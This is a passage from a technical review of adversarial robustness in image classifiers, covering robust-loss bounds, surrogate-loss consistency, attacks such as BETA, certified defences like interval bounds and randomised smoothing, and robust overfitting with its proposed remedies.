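A robust loss of 0.2 limits the robust error to 29%, and a robust loss of 0.05 limits it to 7%. Above a loss of 0.69, the bound exceeds 100% and no longer limits the error. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (Frank, 2025) proves the two-class version for a general loss, where the loss at a score of zero replaces ln 2.

The gradient norm gives no such guarantee. The all-zero network from the previous section has a gradient of exactly zero, but its Φ is 2.303, which correctly gives no assurance of robustness.

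The bound also gives a minimum loss for any given robust error. Robey and colleagues' best checkpoint from PGD-10 training had 44.36% accuracy under APGD, so its robust error on the test images is at least 55.64% and its average worst-case loss on them is at least 0.39. Even the most robust model in Bunzel's comparison, with 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, must have a loss of at least 0.17.

A few examples with very high loss can make the bound loose. If 99 images have a worst-case loss of 0.01 and one has a loss of 20, Φ is 0.21 and the bound is 30%, although the attacker can fool the model on only one image in a hundred. The individual losses are more informative. With ten classes, the attacker cannot fool the model on an image whose worst-case loss is below ln 2, or 0.693. The attacker can certainly fool it if the loss is above ln 10, or 2.303, because the correct class then has a probability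 below 0.1 and cannot be the most likely one. Between these two values, the loss alone doesn't show whether the attacker can succeed.

Φ also depends on the model's confidence. Multiplying all the class scores by the same positive number changes no predictions, so it doesn't change the robust error. But if no attack can fool the classifier, a large multiplier brings Φ close to zero and a tiny one brings it close to 2.303. A robust model can therefore have a high robust loss.

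### Do surrogate losses void all guarantees?

Robey and colleagues argue that replacing the count of errors with a surrogate "voids all guarantees" on the robustness of the trained classifier. Cross-entropy, suitably scaled, is an upper bound on the error. It makes sense for a defender to minimise this bound, because the error cannot exceed it, but an attacker who maximises it may raise the bound without causing an error.

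In their example, an attacker can choose between two outputs. With ten classes and a small offset of 0.01, the numbers are as follows:

| Output | Correct class | Strongest wrong class | Other classes | Prediction | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.10 or less | Right | 2.21 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0 | Wrong | 0.71 |

An attacker who maximises cross-entropy picks A, which is harmless, and misses the adversarial example at B.

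The example assumes that the attacker can reach both outputs, but Robey and colleagues also give a case where this can be checked. A linear classifier has two inputs and three class scores, (−x₂, −x₁, x₁). The image is (0, −1), the correct class has the score −x₂, and the attacker has a Euclidean budget of 0.8. The perturbation with the highest cross-entropy is (0, 0.8). It lowers the correct class's score from 1 to 0.2, but the other two scores stay at 0, so the prediction is still right. A perturbation of about (0.57, 0.57) gives scores of about 0.43, −0.57 and 0.57, so the prediction is wrong, yet its cross-entropy is only 0.92, compared with 0.97 for the harmless perturbation.

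With two classes, cross-entropy depends only on the difference between the two scores, so the perturbation that maximises the loss is also the one most likely to flip the prediction. With three or more classes, an attacker can raise the loss by spreading probability over several wrong classes without making any of them more probable than the correct one.

Robey and colleagues' attack, BETA (best targeted attack), avoids this by working on one wrong class at a time. For each wrong class j, it starts a separate perturbation and uses gradient steps to increase

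(score of class j) − (score of the correct class),

projecting the perturbation back into the budget after each step. On CIFAR-10 this makes nine perturbations, and BETA returns the one with the largest difference. If the maximisation is exact, a positive difference means that the perturbation fools the model, and a negative one means that no adversarial example exists within the budget. In practice the score differences are nonconcave functions of the image, so gradient steps can still miss the maximum.

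On nine leading CIFAR-10 models, 30 steps of BETA left accuracy only 0.03 to 0.17 percentage points higher than AutoAttack did, and took about a fifth of the time on average. A version of APGD that, like BETA, targets one class at a time was slightly stronger than BETA on almost all of the models with the same number of steps.

For training, Robey and colleagues give the two players different objectives. The attacker maximises the score difference, and the defender minimises cross-entropy at the perturbation the attacker returns. The game is therefore non-zero-sum, because one player's gain no longer equals the other's loss.

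Their criticism of attacks is right, but the claim about guarantees goes too far. Suppose the attacker finds the exact maximum of cross-entropy, at the harmless perturbation A. The loss at A is at least as high as the loss at B, which is at least ln 2. So the value 2.21 is still a correct sign that the attacker may be able to fool the model. The mistake is to count A as a successful defence. The exact maximum of an upper bound is also an upper bound on the worst-case error, so if training brings Φ down to 0.2, the robust error on those examples is at most 29%, whichever perturbations achieve the maximum.

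The two-objective formulation does give a tighter bound. Let Φ_M be the average cross-entropy at the perturbations that maximise the score difference. If one of these perturbations fails to fool the model, nothing can, and if it succeeds, the loss there is at least ln 2. Φ_M also cannot exceed Φ, which is the maximum. Therefore

robust error ≤ Φ_M / ln 2 ≤ Φ / ln 2.

In the ten-class example, the loss is 0.71 with the new objective and 2.21 with the old one. Both inequalities need an exact attack, so changing the objective doesn't remove the main practical problem.

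BETA's gradient is also harder to interpret. By Danskin's theorem, one can hold the perturbation fixed when differentiating Φ, because the perturbation maximises the same loss that the defender minimises. BETA's perturbation maximises a different objective, so holding it fixed need not give the gradient of Φ_M, and a point where the measured gradient norm is zero need not be a stationary point of either Φ or Φ_M.

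### Does a lower robust loss mean a more robust model?

The robust loss Φ gives an upper bound on robust error, but a model with a lower Φ can still have a higher robust error. Suppose there are two classes. Under the worst attack, model A gives the correct class a probability of 0.51 on every example, so its robust error is zero and its Φ is 0.67. Model B gives the correct class a probability of 0.497 on 90% of the examples and nearly 1 on the rest, so its robust error is 90% and its Φ is 0.63.

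Le, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, prove that this problem is general. A loss ranks all classifiers in the same order as their robust errors only if it is a positive multiple of the error count plus a constant for each label. Cross-entropy does not qualify because it rewards confidence, whereas such a loss takes a single value for all correct predictions of a label. They also show that for cross-entropy and similar losses, at any positive budget, a classifier with a robust error arbitrarily close to 100% can have a lower worst-case loss than one with no robust errors. On CIFAR-10, they used attacks to estimate both cross-entropy and classification error, and found pairs of trained networks that the two measures ranked in opposite orders.

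Further training may correct the order. If we multiply both models' scores in the example by 100, Φ falls to about 0.02 for A and rises to about 1.3 for B. This suggests a different test of a surrogate loss, which is whether the robust error approaches its minimum whenever the robust loss does. A loss that passes this test for every data distribution is called consistent. The definition usually allows the classifier to be any function, so it ignores the limits of particular architectures.

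Common convex losses such as the logistic loss are consistent without an attacker but not with one. The first negative results concerned calibration, which is roughly consistency at a single input and is necessary for consistency. *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification* (Bao, Scott and Sugiyama, 2020) showed that no convex loss is calibrated for linear models. *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses* (Awasthi, Frank and colleagues, 2021) extended the result to generalised linear models and a class of ReLU functions, and *A Finer Calibration Analysis for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) extended it to neural networks.

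In *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification*, Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues (2022) objected that these papers count a score of exactly zero as wrong for both labels. When both labels are equally likely for an input, a convex loss is lowest at a score of zero, which is then always wrong. Convex losses would therefore fail even without an attacker, which contradicts the classical theory. Meunier and colleagues assigned a score of zero to one of the labels instead and still found that no convex loss is calibrated or consistent under attack, so the dispute affects the proofs more than the conclusion.

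A classifier can have a robust loss near the minimum and still get every example wrong under attack. Frank and Niles-Weed (2023) show this in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification*, with a counterexample adapted from Meunier and colleagues. Both labels are equally likely at every input, and the attacker can move any input to any other. A constant classifier gets half the examples right, and no classifier does better. Suppose instead that a classifier has a score of 0.01 at one point and −0.01 everywhere else. The attacker moves every positive example to a point with a negative score, and every negative example to the single point with a positive score. The robust error is then 100%, but the logistic loss is 0.698, compared with a minimum of 0.693. Shrinking the scores further brings the loss arbitrarily close to the minimum, while the robust error stays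 at 100%.

The problem is that a convex loss φ has its lowest average for evenly split labels at a score of zero, right on the decision boundary, where the slightest variation in the score changes the prediction. Frank and Niles-Weed prove that this is the only obstacle. A loss is consistent under attack exactly when some score s satisfies

½φ(s) + ½φ(−s) < φ(0).

The ρ-margin loss meets this condition. It is 1 for scores below zero, falls linearly to 0 at a score of ρ, and stays at 0 for higher scores. At s = ρ the average is 0.5, while φ(0) is 1.

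But the ρ-margin loss makes a small gradient even less informative. If every example has a negative score under the worst attack, the loss is flat at all of them, so the gradient of the robust loss is zero. A classifier that is wrong on every example can therefore be exactly stationary. Cross-entropy still gives such a model a training signal, because its slope is steepest where the model is confidently wrong.

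The counterexample is also unusual, since real labels are rarely coin flips at every input. Convex losses do better under two kinds of condition:

- If some classifier has no robust errors at all, Meunier and colleagues show that every loss that is calibrated without an attacker is consistent with one. This is the case if the two classes are always more than 2ε apart.
- If the data have a continuous distribution, Frank (2024), in *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, shows that a convex loss is consistent exactly when the most robust classifier is unique, apart from changes that do not affect its robust error.

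For example, suppose the two classes follow bell curves with the same width and means of −1 and 1. The most robust classifier is unique for budgets below 1. At larger budgets, the attacker can move more than half of each class across a boundary at zero, so a constant classifier does better. The two constant classifiers, one for each label, are equally good, so consistency fails. If the curves instead have the same mean and different widths, the best classifier is unique at every budget. Frank notes that nobody has a general way to check uniqueness for data with more than one dimension, such as photographs.

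Consistency alone doesn't establish how low the loss must be. Frank's 2025 paper gives rates for some distributions. In one example, the classes occupy two separate intervals, a quarter of the labels in each are wrong, and the budget is too small to move an input across the midpoint of the gap. For logistic loss, the robust error then exceeds its minimum by at most about 20 times the amount by which the robust loss exceeds its own. This bound guarantees a robust error within one percentage point of the minimum if the robust loss is within about 0.0005 of its minimum.

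*Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) proposes smooth adversarial losses and proves similar bounds for more than two classes and restricted families of models. All these results assume that the loss is close to its minimum, and a small gradient norm does not show that it is.

### Bounds from below and above

To use the bound Φ/ln 2, a defender needs an upper limit on Φ. An attack supplies a lower one, because it returns the loss at one allowed perturbation and the maximum can only be higher:

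average loss under an attack ≤ Φ ≤ any certified bound.

Dividing the loss under an attack by ln 2 therefore gives no guarantee. After catastrophic overfitting, for example, APGD made Robey and colleagues' FGSM-trained network misclassify every test image, so its average worst-case loss on those images was at least 0.69, however low its loss under FGSM was.

One common estimate of the robust loss adds ε times the size of the input gradient to the clean loss. Chu (2026) points out in *Concave Certificates* that this estimate is accurate only as ε shrinks to zero and is not an upper bound. A Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the loss can change anywhere, does give an upper bound, though often a loose one.

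In the one-weight model with w = 0.94, a correctly labelled example at x = 1 has a clean loss of 0.330 and a true worst-case loss of 0.357 for a budget of 0.1. The loss can't change faster than 0.94 per unit of x, so the Lipschitz bound is 0.330 + 0.094 = 0.424. The gradient estimate is 0.356, which is slightly too low because the loss curves upwards in x. For the same reason, the gradient estimate for a ReLU network can't exceed the true worst case if the whole box lies in one linear region.

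### A stationarity theorem and a certificate in one paper

Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, prove both a convergence theorem and an upper bound on the worst-case loss. Their attacker has no fixed budget but pays a penalty for moving the image. With the squared Euclidean distance as the cost, the penalised loss of an image x is

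P(θ, x) = max over x′ of [ℓ(θ, x′, y) − γ‖x′ − x‖²],

where γ > 0 sets the price. A higher price means smaller perturbations. Training minimises the average of P over the examples.

The convergence theorem assumes a smooth loss, limited gradient noise and a γ large enough to make the attacker's problem strongly concave. Under these assumptions, it bounds the average squared norm of the parameter gradient. The bound has almost the same form as the one from Wang and colleagues, and it also doesn't limit the loss at the stationary point.

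The certificate comes from a separate argument, which takes three steps:

1. By the definition of the maximum, every x′ satisfies ℓ(θ, x′, y) − γ‖x′ − x‖² ≤ P(θ, x).
2. If x′ is within a Euclidean distance ε of x, its penalty is at most γε², so ℓ(θ, x′, y) ≤ P(θ, x) + γε².
3. Since this holds for every allowed x′, it holds for the worst one. Averaging over the examples gives

Φ(θ) ≤ γε² + average of P(θ, x).

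None of the three steps requires θ to be stationary. The inequality holds for a trained, random or all-zero network, and for any γ. For example, if γ = 2, ε = 0.2 and the average penalised loss is 0.12, then Φ is at most 0.08 + 0.12 = 0.2, so the robust error is at most 29%.

| Assumption | Convergence theorem | Certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth loss | Needed | Needed only to compute P efficiently |
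| Large γ | Needed | Needed only to compute P efficiently |
| Limited gradient noise | Needed | Not needed |
| Bounded loss | Not needed | Needed only for the version about new data |
| Converged training | – | Not needed |
| Conclusion | The average squared gradient norm is small | The worst-case loss is at most a known number |

Computing P is the hard part. An attack that stops short of the maximum returns a value below P, and a certificate based on that value is not valid. Sinha and colleagues show that finding the worst perturbation is NP-hard for ReLU networks, so they recommend smooth activation functions. In their MNIST experiment, with a smooth network and a γ of about 0.37, the attacker's problem was strongly concave for 98% of the training images.

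The large penalty also restricts the method to small budgets. A corner of the CIFAR-10 box at ε = 8/255 is a Euclidean distance of 1.74 from the image, so covering the whole box makes the γε² term about 3γ. The bound on the robust error then exceeds 100% unless γ is below 0.23, even if the penalised loss is zero. In Sinha and colleagues' experiments, their method matched or beat other adversarial training methods against imperceptible perturbations, but did worse against large ones.

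### Interval bounds

Interval bounds apply to ReLU networks and do not require concavity. Computed one layer at a time, they give a lower and an upper limit on each unit's value over the whole box of allowed images.

1. The input limits are x − ε and x + ε for every pixel value.
2. Let c be the midpoints of the intervals entering a linear layer and r their half-widths. The midpoints of the layer's outputs are Wc + b and their half-widths are |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights.
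3. A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so applying it to the two limits gives the new limits.
4. At the output, the certificate compares the lowest possible score of the correct class with the highest possible score of every other class. If the correct class still wins, no attack within the budget can succeed.

Putting these pessimistic scores into cross-entropy gives an upper bound on the image's worst-case loss. Averaging these bounds over images gives an upper bound on Φ. The calculation takes about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network.

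A network with two hidden units, h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), predicts the correct class when m = h₁ + h₂ − 1 is positive. For the input (1, 0) and ε = 0.1, each hidden unit lies between 0.8 and 1.2, so m is at least 0.6 and no attack can change the prediction. At ε = 0.3, each unit lies between 0.4 and 1.6, which gives a lower limit of −0.2 for m, so the certificate fails. No attack can succeed here either, because both units are active for every allowed input and m therefore equals 2x₁ − 1, which is at least 0.4.

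The interval calculation is too pessimistic because it treats the two units separately. h₁ reaches its lowest value only when x₂ = −0.3, and h₂ only when x₂ = 0.3, so no image can produce both. In a deep network, these errors accumulate from layer to layer, so the intervals for an ordinarily trained network are usually too wide to certify anything.

One remedy is to train on the interval bound itself, usually while gradually increasing the perturbation budget. The network then learns weights that keep the intervals narrow, which limits what it can represent and lowers its accuracy. A low value of this training loss guarantees few robust errors on the training images. A small gradient norm still doesn't guarantee this, because the all-zero network is also a stationary point of this loss, where the bound is 2.303.

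Researchers usually report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the model classifies correctly with a proof that no allowed perturbation changes the prediction. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy, while accuracy under an attack is an upper bound. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, SortNet, a 2022 architecture designed for tight bounds, reached a certified accuracy of about 40%. Bunzel's 2026 comparison reports 75.28% under AutoAttack, but for a different network, so the gap reflects looser proofs, less accurate certified models, several years of progress and any successful attacks that AutoAttack missed.

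### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing certifies a new classifier built from an existing one. This smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the image, runs the original network on each noisy copy and returns the most common prediction.

A small change to the image barely changes the distribution of noisy copies, so it can't change the vote by much. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise in each pixel value, and let q be the probability that the original network returns the correct class on a noisy copy. If the attacker moves the image by a Euclidean distance r, this probability remains at least

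N(N⁻¹(q) − r/σ),

where N is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The worst case is a network whose decision boundary is a flat plane at right angles to the attacker's direction. The correct class keeps its majority as long as this probability is above one half, which gives a certified radius of

r = σ · N⁻¹(q).

With σ = 0.5, a network that is right on 90% of noisy copies has a certified radius of 0.64, and one that is right on 99% has a radius of 1.16. The formula doesn't require smoothness, concavity or knowledge of the network's weights. It also certifies the prediction directly, without going through Φ.

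Nobody can compute q exactly for a deep network, so the certificate uses a statistical lower bound on it. If the network classifies all of 1,000 noisy copies correctly, q is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, and the radius for σ = 0.5 is 1.23. If it classifies all of 100,000 copies correctly, the radius is 1.91. Certifying an image therefore takes thousands of runs of the network, and each certificate has a small chance of being wrong.

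More noise increases the radius for a given q but makes the image harder to recognise. In 2022, a method that first denoised the copies with a pretrained diffusion model reached a certified accuracy of about 65% on CIFAR-10 at a Euclidean radius of 0.5.

That figure isn't comparable with SortNet's 40%, because the two assume different attackers. A Euclidean ball of radius 0.5 contains an ℓ∞ box of radius at most about 2.3/255. Containing the usual 8/255 box requires a Euclidean radius of 1.74. To certify that radius with σ = 0.5, the original network would have to classify about 99.975% of noisy copies correctly.

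## Why robustness on new data can fall as training converges

Most of the results so far concern the robust loss on the training images. For new images, what matters is the population robust loss, the expected worst-case loss on a new example:

Φ_pop(θ) = E over (x, y) of [max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of ℓ(θ, x + δ, y)].

The difference Φ_pop(θ) − Φ(θ) is the robust generalisation gap. Training can widen this gap by more than it lowers Φ. When this happens, robust accuracy on new images peaks partway through training and then declines, while the robust loss on the training images keeps falling. Researchers call this robust overfitting.

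### Two losses and two gradients

For weights chosen without using the training set, ∇Φ is a good estimate of ∇Φ_pop. It averages over n random examples, so its typical error is s/√n, where s measures how much the gradient varies between examples. With 50,000 images, that is about 0.4% of s. But training uses these same images to find weights where the gradient is small, so this error estimate does not apply to the weights it finds.

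The one-weight model shows how far apart the two gradients can be. In the population, a quarter of the labels are wrong. In a training set of four examples, all the labels will be right about one time in three. Training then raises w indefinitely. At w = 10, with ε = 0.1, the values are:

| | Training set | Population |
|---|---|---|
| Robust loss | 0.0001 | 2.75 |
| Gradient norm | 0.0001 | 0.275 |

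The model is almost exactly stationary on its training set, but its loss on new data is about four times that of a model that always guesses. Its robust error on new data is still 25%, the lowest possible here, because a model with a single weight has few ways to predict badly. Larger networks can predict badly in many more ways.

### Robust overfitting

The founding experiment is by Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*. They trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 against PGD-10 at the usual budget, and cut the learning rate after 100 and 150 epochs (passes through the training set). Shortly after the first cut, the robust test error reached its lowest value, 43.2%. By the end of training it was 51.4%. The same thing happened on other data sets:

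| Data set | Attack | Best robust test error | Final robust test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Euclidean, 128/255 | 28.4% | 31.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

For ImageNet, they took a publicly released robust model and simply kept training it.

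The sudden cut in the learning rate does not cause the rise in robust test error. With smoother schedules, the error curve was smoother but still turned upwards, and its lowest point was higher than with the sudden cut. Larger networks had lower robust error both at their best and at the end of training, but their final error was still higher than their best.

A defender can avoid the decline by stopping training early, and can choose when to stop without using the test set. Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 training images and kept the checkpoint that did best on them. For a pre-activation ResNet-18, this gave a robust test error of 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for the checkpoint with the lowest robust test error.

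The effect of early stopping also changes how earlier progress should be interpreted. With early stopping, PGD training reached a robust error of 42.3%, compared with the 43.4% reported for TRADES on the same architecture against the same 20-step attack. TRADES, a popular method that trains on clean images and penalises changes in the prediction under attack, had appeared to improve greatly on PGD training. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end, its robust error rose from 44.1% to 50.6%.

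They tracked losses and errors rather than the gradient norm, so the link to stationarity is indirect. It goes through the loss. If the correct class has probability p, the gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the class scores has length at most √2(1 − p), which is at most √2 times the loss. Let J be the most that the scores can change per unit of movement in the weights. Then, wherever Φ has a gradient,

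‖∇Φ(θ)‖ ≤ √2 · J · Φ(θ).

As Φ approaches zero, the gradient must too, unless the network becomes more sensitive to its weights, which can happen. Liu, Salzmann and colleagues found that the batch gradient norm late in training was larger for larger budgets. Rice and colleagues' result therefore shows that robustness can worsen while the robust training loss falls, but only suggests that it can also worsen while the gradient norm falls.

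### Does a better attack objective remove the problem?

Robey and colleagues argue that robust overfitting occurs because the attack used in training optimizes the wrong objective, and that training with their attack, BETA, eliminates it. As in their FGSM experiment, they compared the best and last checkpoints of ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. Each cell below gives the robust accuracy of the best checkpoint, then that of the last. The number after BETA is the number of attack steps.

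| Training | PGD-40 | BETA-10 | APGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-10 | 45.91 → 39.45 | 43.64 → 40.21 | 44.36 → 42.62 |
| TRADES | 47.76 → 42.92 | 44.31 → 40.97 | 43.34 → 41.33 |
| BETA-5 | 43.94 → 42.56 | 42.62 → 42.61 | 41.44 → 41.02 |
| BETA-10 | 45.22 → 45.00 | 44.54 → 44.36 | 44.32 → 44.12 |
| BETA-20 | 49.20 → 48.70 | 46.91 → 45.90 | 45.27 → 45.25 |

The PGD-trained network loses 6.5 percentage points of robust accuracy under PGD-40 but only 1.7 under APGD. Its last checkpoint scores higher under APGD than under PGD-40, which is odd because APGD is usually the stronger attack. At least 3.2% of the test images must have fooled the network under PGD-40 but not under APGD. Each figure is an upper bound on robust accuracy, so it's safer to compare the lowest one for each checkpoint. By that measure, the PGD-trained network falls from 43.64% to 39.45%, and the BETA-10 network only from 44.32%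 to 44.12%.

BETA training nearly removes the decline in this experiment, but "eliminates" is a little strong because the BETA-5 network still loses 1.4 points under PGD-40 and the BETA-20 network loses 1.0 under BETA-10. BETA also needs about nine times as many input gradients as PGD for the same number of steps, because it attacks each wrong class separately.

The explanation is less convincing than the result. BETA's defender still minimises average cross-entropy on the same training images, and even a perfect attack on those images provides no information about new ones. Other methods, described below, reduce the decline to a similar size without using BETA's objective. A cleaner test would use two classes, where BETA's objective and cross-entropy have the same worst perturbation. If robust overfitting still occurred, the attack objective could not be the cause.

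### Fitting random labels

How little can a good fit to attacked training images mean? Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, replaced the CIFAR-10 labels with random ones and trained a wide residual network at ε = 8/255. The results for TRADES, in per cent, were:

| Labels | Augmentation and weight decay | Robust training accuracy | Clean test accuracy | Robust test accuracy |
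|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | No | 99.65 | 77.53 | 37.47 |
| Random | No | 99.55 | 9.79 | 0.15 |
| True | Yes | 97.28 | 84.26 | 49.16 |
| Random | Yes | 69.62 | 9.67 | 0.24 |

When trained without augmentation (random crops and flips) or weight decay, the two networks look equally robust on their training images, but one has memorised those images and learned nothing about the classes. On new images, its accuracy under attack is much lower than the 10% a constant classifier would get. An attack can't change a constant classifier's output, but the memorising network assigns different classes to different small regions, so a small perturbation can almost always reach a wrong answer.

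Ordinary PGD training could not fit the random labels at all, even though it classifies almost every attacked training image correctly when the labels are true. Larger networks, weaker attacks and other optimisers did not help. A perturbation budget of 1/255 did help, but 2/255 was already too large.

Dong and colleagues blame unstable gradients. Suppose the parameter gradient of the clean loss changes by at most K per unit of movement in the image. Then, between weights θ₁ and θ₂, the gradient of an example's worst-case loss changes by at most

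(change in the clean gradient) + 2εK.

The extra term doesn't shrink as θ₁ and θ₂ get closer, because the worst perturbation can jump. This makes instability possible but doesn't prove that it occurs, though the measurements support it. Near the starting weights, the PGD gradient changed abruptly while the clean and TRADES gradients changed smoothly. PGD gradients from successive epochs also pointed in less similar directions. When training started with the clean loss and gradually shifted to the attacked loss, the network did fit the random labels, so the earlier failure was due to optimisation rather than a lack of capacity.

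Unlike Rice and colleagues, they measured the norm of the parameter gradient. But they computed the norm for each example separately and then averaged the norms, and that average can be large even where ∇Φ is zero.

### Too little data

Learning a robust classifier can take far more examples than learning an accurate one. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues proved this for a simple distribution in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018). The label y is +1 or −1, and the input is y·m plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ in each of d coordinates, where m is an unknown vector of length √d. If σ is at most a small multiple of d^(1/4), one example is enough to learn a linear classifier with an error of at most 1%. On the order of ε²√d examples are enough for a low robust error when ε is a small constant. With fewer than order ε²√d/ln d examples, every learning algorithm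 has an expected robust error close to 50%.

For example, let d = 3,072, σ = 4 and ε = 0.5, and let every coordinate of m be 1 or −1. The classifier's weights are the average of yx over the training examples. With one training example, the error is below 0.1% on clean inputs but about 98% under attack. The error under attack falls to about 12% with five examples and about 0.2% with ten.

Each weight contains some estimation error. The effects of these errors mostly cancel on a clean input, but they add up under attack because the attack reduces the classifier's margin by ε‖w‖₁. With one training example, this reduction is about 3.3 times what it would be with exact weights.

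Schmidt and colleagues suggest that CIFAR-10 may be too small. Their wide residual network fitted the attacked training images fully and classified about 87% of clean test images correctly, but only 47% under attack. On MNIST, whose pixels are nearly all black or white, the gap was small. They also analysed a distribution with binary inputs, where rounding each input value before classifying it removes most of the need for extra data.

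A shortage of data can explain why the gap is large, but not by itself why it grows, since the best and last checkpoints were trained on the same images.

### Hard examples and sharp minima

One explanation for the decline is that the network learns typical images first and then memorises the hard ones. Some photographs are so ambiguous that no classifier should be confident about every allowed perturbation of them, yet training pushes the network to assign a probability of 1 to the labelled class. Dong and colleagues call such labels noisy, even when they are correct for the clean image.

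In support of this, they found no robust overfitting at small budgets, where the label usually still fits the altered image. The difficulty of the hard examples also seems to be a property of the data. Two networks trained from different random starts ranked more than 90% of image pairs in the same order by robust loss. Many of the hardest images were difficult to recognise, and some may be mislabelled. The strongest evidence is that limiting the network's confidence on these images prevents most of the decline, as the figures below show.

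A related explanation is how sharply Φ curves around the final weights, which the gradient norm at a stationary point doesn't measure. Suppose that near its minimum the training loss is aθ²/2, and that the population loss has the same shape but with its minimum shifted by 0.1. At θ = 0 the training gradient is zero for any a, but the population loss exceeds its minimum by 0.005a, which is 0.005 for a flat minimum with a = 1 and 0.5 for a sharp one with a = 100.

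Dong and colleagues compared four measures of complexity across networks trained on true and random labels: two based on the size of the weights, one on the curvature of the loss with respect to the input image, and one on the flatness of the loss with respect to the weights. On the first three, networks trained on random labels could score as less complex than those trained on true labels, despite their very large generalisation gap. Flatness tracked the gap more reliably, but this is only a correlation, and rescaling a ReLU network's layers can change both its flatness and its gradient norm.

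### Features that classes share

*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (Wei, Guo and Wang, 2025) proposes that the network unlearns useful features that classes share. A wheel, for example, is evidence for both "automobile" and "truck", so it helps the network rule out the other eight classes but also raises the score of one wrong class. Early in training, the benefit outweighs the harm. Once the robust loss is low, the network can reduce it further by ignoring wheels and relying on features that only one class has.

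To test this, they used attacked test images to compute how much each feature in the network's last hidden layer contributes to each class's score. They then added up the positive similarities between classes to get a sharing score. For a network trained at ε = 8/255, this score was 16.7 after ten epochs, 25.6 at the best checkpoint and 9.0 at the end. Robust accuracy at the same points was 36.9%, 47.8% and 42.5%. At ε = 2/255, where robust overfitting is mild, the sharing score hardly changed between the best and last checkpoints, and the change grew as ε increased to 8/255.

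At still larger budgets, the decline in robust accuracy shrinks again, from 5.3 points at 8/255 to 3.2 at 16/255. Wei and colleagues explain that the best checkpoint at 16/255 has a sharing score of only 17.5, so the network has less to forget.

These are also correlations, and the accompanying theory addresses a slightly different problem. For a three-class linear model, the theorem shows that above a certain budget, minimising the robust loss gives shared features a weight of zero, although a positive weight would lower the robust error. The loss is averaged over the whole population, so the model would make this mistake even with unlimited data. Here a lower robust loss again goes with a higher robust error, whereas in robust overfitting the robust loss on the test images also rises.

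### Bounds that grow with the number of steps

Stability theory concerns how much the trained weights would change if one training example were different. If they would change very little, the model can't depend heavily on any one example, and its loss on new data must be close to its training loss. Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022) applied this theory to the robust loss in *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training*.

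Suppose two training runs use data sets that differ in one example, and the loss is convex in the weights. L is an upper bound on how fast the loss changes with the weights, and α is the step size.

1. When both runs draw the same example, a smooth loss would not push them apart. The robust loss can push them apart by up to αη, where η = 2εL_θx, because the worst perturbations for the two sets of weights may differ.
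2. With probability 1/n, a run draws the example that differs. This pushes them apart by up to another 2αL.
3. After T steps, the expected distance is therefore at most (η + 2L/n)Tα. Multiplying by L gives

expected generalisation gap ≤ L(η + 2L/n)Tα.

More data shrinks the second term but not the first. Suppose L = 1, L_θx = 0.1, ε = 8/255, n = 50,000 and Tα = 10. The bound is then 0.0004 without an attacker and 0.063 with one. Taking ten times as many steps raises these bounds to 0.004 and 0.63.

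The theorems on convergence pull the other way, since their bounds improve with more steps. For convex losses, the remaining optimisation error includes a term D²/(Tα), where D is the distance from the starting weights to the best ones. The sum of this term and the generalisation bound is smallest when

Tα = D / √(Lη + 2L²/n).

With D = 1, that is about 158 without an attacker and 13 with one, so adversarial training should stop about twelve times sooner in this illustration.

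The argument explains why early stopping could help, but the bound doesn't prove that robustness will fall. Xiao and colleagues also give a lower bound that grows like √T, but it applies only to the distance between the weights, and only for specially constructed functions. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, robust test accuracy did fall faster at larger budgets, up to 10/255. Wei and colleagues' results at 12/255 and 16/255 go against that trend.

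These bounds are also necessarily loose. *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training* (2024) points out that uniform stability does not depend on the data distribution. Such a bound for a training method must therefore also be large enough to cover random labels, where TRADES had a gap of more than 99 points in robust accuracy.

### How far the remedies go

Early stopping worked better than the usual remedies for overfitting when Rice and colleagues compared them on a pre-activation ResNet-18. When they trained the network to the end, its robust test error was 55.2% with the best setting of weight decay, 49.1% when they blended pairs of images and 48.8% when they masked part of each image. Early stopping alone gave 46.9%. The most robust model is therefore usually not the one with the lowest robust training loss, and a defender who trains until the loss converges as tightly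 as possible may deploy a less robust one.

Methods that soften the training labels do better. Temporal ensembling, which Dong and colleagues adapted to adversarial training, keeps a running average of the network's predictions for each image and penalises departures from it. Distillation trains the network partly on another network's predictions. Weight averaging uses the average of the weights over many steps. The table gives the percentage accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack.

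| Training | Best checkpoint | Final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 47.74 | 41.84 |
| PGD with label smoothing | 49.02 | 44.39 |
| Self-adaptive training | 50.21 | 49.73 |
| Distillation and weight averaging | 50.42 | 49.83 |
| Temporal ensembling | 50.59 | 49.62 |

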